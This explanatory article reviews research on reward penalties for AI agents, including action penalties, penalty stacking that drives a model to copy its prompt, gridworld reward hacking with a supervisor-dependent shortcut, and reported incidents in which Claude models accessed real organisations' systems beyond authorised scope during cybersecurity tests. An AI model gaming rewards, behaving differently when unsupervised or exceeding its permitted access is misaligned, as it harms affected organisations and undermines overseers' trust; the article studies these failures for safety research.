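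*RLVP* also had a model judge its own violations on customer-service tasks, instead of using the rule-checking program. The model caught every violation, and about 6 percent of the violations it reported were false. But agents trained on its verdicts completed no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the program's verdicts. Training on the program's verdicts was not reliable either. Those agents had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which one perfect run and two complete failures would give.

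### Ruling out passivity

The most realistic test of the method used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent works by typing commands into a computer. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. *RLVP* reports averages over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model:

| | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and action penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
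| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty made violations almost six times rarer, and the difference in completed tasks is small compared with the variation between runs. The penalised agent was not passive, since it averaged about 13 productive actions per episode. The first two results alone could not show this, because an agent that had mostly stopped working could also produce them. If the agent trained only on outcomes refused 82 percent of its tasks and otherwise behaved as before, it would average about 0.67 violations and fewer than one productive action per episode. Its success rate would drop to about 2 percent, which could be hard to tell from 9.7 percent when the rate varies by 6 points or more between runs.

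A count of productive actions can also mislead, especially if training rewards those actions. In another software-repair experiment, an 8-billion-parameter agent earned credit for running tests and making edits, and lost points for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. Its productive actions rose to 6.5 per episode in one run and 11.4 in another, compared with about 1.5 for agents trained on outcomes alone. *RLVP* acknowledges that part of this increase follows directly from the credit. The penalised actions became rarer even though the agent was doing more, so it had not avoided them by being inactive. But it still repaired essentially no programs, and neither did the agents trained on outcomes alone. On TerminalBench, three times as many productive actions likewise did not lead to more completed tasks.

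### Penalties that add up

A model can also avoid penalties by producing something harmless but useless. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. Each post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8 points, and earned more if it resembled successful past posts.

After about 100 training steps, all eight posts in each group were identical, containing only the article's title and a link. The change would have been hard to see in the average reward. In an early group that Krishnan and Evans report, rewards ranged from 0.21 to 0.48 and averaged 0.364. In a later group, when the posts had begun to converge, rewards ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38 but averaged 0.360.

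Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model learned to produce identical posts because these generated no training signal, which made them "safe". But the absence of a training signal is not a reward. A simpler explanation is that the plain title avoided penalties, and once all eight posts were the same, training had no better post to learn from.

The next penalty, for posts that were too similar to one another, led the model to repeat phrases within a post, so repetition was penalised too. With several penalties in force, the model began to copy its prompt, then the general instructions used in training, then other familiar text. Copying seemed to be the safest option because any original post risked several penalties at once.

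The paper gives the maximum total of the original penalties as 0.85 points in one place, but later reports that the team cut it from 2.8 to 0.85. The listed penalties are 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt, 0.1 for lack of diversity, 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition, 0.2 for certain patterns and 0.2 for an empty response. They add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, so they are probably the values after the cut. A drop from 2.8 to 0.85 is also about 70 percent, which fits the reported cut of 60 to 75 percent.

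The break-even formula shows how much this cut could matter. Suppose an original post earns 0.5 if it avoids the penalties, and a copied post always earns 0.2. With a penalty of 2.8, writing an original post is worthwhile only if the risk of the penalty is below 0.3 / 3.3, or about 9 percent. Cutting the penalty to 0.85 raises this limit to 0.3 / 1.35, or about 22 percent.

Krishnan and Evans recommend that the combined penalties not exceed half of the typical positive reward. Their own reduced total exceeds this limit, because half of 0.8 is 0.4. The rule does not account for how often the penalties apply, and it is based on one team's experience with one small model, without a controlled comparison of penalty sizes. A more general precaution is to add up all the penalties that a single response could receive, since several may apply to the same fault.

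### Giving up early to save tokens

Developers often penalise long reasoning because every token, the unit of text a model processes, takes computing time. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, warn that an agent can avoid such a penalty by giving up on questions it has not solved. Their agent is a controller that guides another model's reasoning and decides when to stop, within a given token budget. They therefore added a penalty for stopping early with a wrong answer:

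R = 1 + α · min(b, 0) if the answer is right

R = −α · |b| if the answer is wrong

Here b is the share of the budget left at the end, which is negative if the reasoning went over budget, and α was 0.5. A correct answer with 60 percent of the budget left earns the full 1 point, while a wrong one loses 0.3. Going 50 percent over budget costs 0.25 points whether the answer is right or wrong. (In practice, the penalties did not apply within 10 percent of the budget.)

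Xia and colleagues compared this reward with a version that had no penalty for stopping early. They used problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Token budget | Full reward: accuracy | Full reward: tokens used | No penalty for stopping early: accuracy | No penalty for stopping early: tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,499 | 29.3% | 3,366 | 31.3% | 3,033 |
| 7,498 | 51.3% | 6,711 | 42.7% | 5,463 |
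| 9,997 | 60.0% | 8,200 | 46.7% | 5,550 |
| 12,497 | 58.0% | 10,012 | 42.0% | 5,814 |

Without the penalty for stopping early, the controller used fewer than 6,000 tokens even when its budget was more than twice that. This is timid behaviour, but the reward as written does not fully explain it. The reward did not penalise reasoning within the budget, so the best policy would have kept going as long as there was any chance of finding the answer. The controller had probably learned to stop early in general, not only when it was about to exceed the budget.

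The extra penalty can create the opposite fault, by giving the controller a reason to continue without making progress. If it can't solve a problem, it loses 0.3 points by stopping with 60 percent of the budget left and nothing by using up the budget. The results do not show how often this happened, but at the largest budget the controller used about 1,800 more tokens than at the next largest and was no more accurate.

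### An agent that misread the map

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes a test of existing models, without further training, on text versions of the safety gridworlds, with their visible rewards and hidden scores. The prompt showed a grid of characters and identified the model's symbol and its four possible moves, but did not mention the goal, the hazards or the rewards.

One grid had a row of lava between the agent and its goal. In a successful episode, GPT-5-mini went round the lava, reached the goal in ten steps and scored 40. In a failed one, it moved along below the lava and tracked its column incorrectly. Its reasoning placed it "directly underneath the clear gap", but when it moved up, it entered the lava and scored −55. Its average score over 100 episodes was −34. If every episode had scored either 40 or −55, this would mean it reached the goal about 22 percent of the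 time.

A count of lava deaths would make this agent look reckless, but it was trying to avoid the lava and had misread its position. A larger penalty for lava would not correct its counting. To check this explanation, a designer could add the agent's row and column to the prompt. If the agent then stopped entering the lava, the misreading was the cause. If it continued, its written reasoning probably did not accurately explain its moves.

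Misreading can also make an agent look safe. In another grid, the agent might meet a tile that could shut it down, and the hidden score rewarded it for not avoiding shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored almost perfectly on this measure, but only because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it.

### What the visible reward favoured

The study also trained models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on four of the grids. On an island surrounded by water, most of them learned to walk into the water. They appeared to treat the water as the goal, since both ended the episode. Drowning quickly also lost fewer points than wandering, which lost 1 point per step for up to 50 steps. But reaching the goal earned about 45 points, so walking into the water was a learning failure. One 14-billion-parameter model did learn to reach the goal.

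*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* also attributes the failures on two other grids to a lack of exploration, but the rewards suggest a different cause. In the boat race, the larger trained models went back and forth over one arrow and earned about 22 points, with a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track properly and earned 24 points, with a hidden score of 48. The trained models would therefore have gained only about 2 points by finding the proper route.

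Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the returns for a version of the other grid, the one with the supervisor:

| Route | Visible reward, supervisor present | Visible reward, supervisor absent | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Detour | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The best policy for the visible reward takes the detour under supervision and the shortcut otherwise. If the supervisor is present half the time, this policy averages 44 points of visible reward and a hidden score of 29. The trained 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and about 25. If the model's grid had similar returns, the model had nearly learned the best policy for the visible reward, which was misspecified, and more exploration would not have made it safer.

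Gallego kept the visible reward but added a separate warning signal. A language model planned its moves. After every three episodes, it rewrote its own instructions using the rewards and a list of the dangerous steps. The warnings did not include a description of the danger. After three rounds, the median number of warnings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was zero on all five grids.

The agent did not fall into the inaction trap, probably because it still had the reward for reaching the goal. In a grid where the quick route left a box permanently stuck in a corner, it learned a safer route that earned 43 points instead of 45 but raised the hidden score from 35 to 43. With the absent supervisor, its median hidden score was only 25, so a median of zero warnings did not mean it always behaved safely.

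The evidence is mixed for Gallego's further conclusion that models become less safe if they revise their instructions using the reward alone. In the boat race, Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it did not gain reward by acting less safely. In a grid with an item that made later moves mostly random, revising by reward alone raised the hidden score from −4 to 44. Each test had only three repetitions, and the evidence that warnings help is stronger than the evidence that revising by reward alone does harm.

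The warnings also came from the hidden score, though a person or a monitoring program might provide similar ones outside a test environment. When half of the safe steps triggered false warnings, the hidden score fell by an average of 15 percent across the five grids, but by 59 percent in the grid with the supervisor.

### When an agent discounts evidence of harm

The agent in the lava was just wrong about where it was, but a mistaken belief only partly explains the cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

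Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned. It found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. The false instructions explain why a model might at first assume that its actions were harmless, but not why it would keep assuming so as contrary evidence appeared.

An agent can be reckless in this way even if it gives harm the right weight. Suppose it should act only if the chance that a system is real is below 1 percent. It starts with an estimate of 0.5 percent, then sees evidence that is 50 times more likely if the system is real. Its estimate should rise to

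(0.005 × 50) / (0.005 × 50 + 0.995) = 0.20

An agent that discounts the evidence keeps its estimate of the risk near 0.5 percent and goes ahead. A larger penalty for harm might stop it, but would also make it too cautious when it really is in a simulation. It is better to correct how the agent estimates the risk.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published nine days earlier, attributes the incidents known at the time to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One is motivated reasoning, which could make an agent underestimate a risk. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which means the agent accepts too much risk even when it estimates the risk correctly.

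Those findings describe how the models reasoned and acted, but don't identify which training rewards, if any, caused the behaviour. *RLVP*'s experiments suggest that rewarding results while ignoring harm along the way could produce such an agent, but the incidents alone cannot show that this happened. Testing it would require training similar models with different rewards and comparing their behaviour. Anthropic has also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents.

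The number of incidents is a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way if it had the chance. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four, but many of those transcripts had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a more useful figure because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could be from about 10 to 36 percent.
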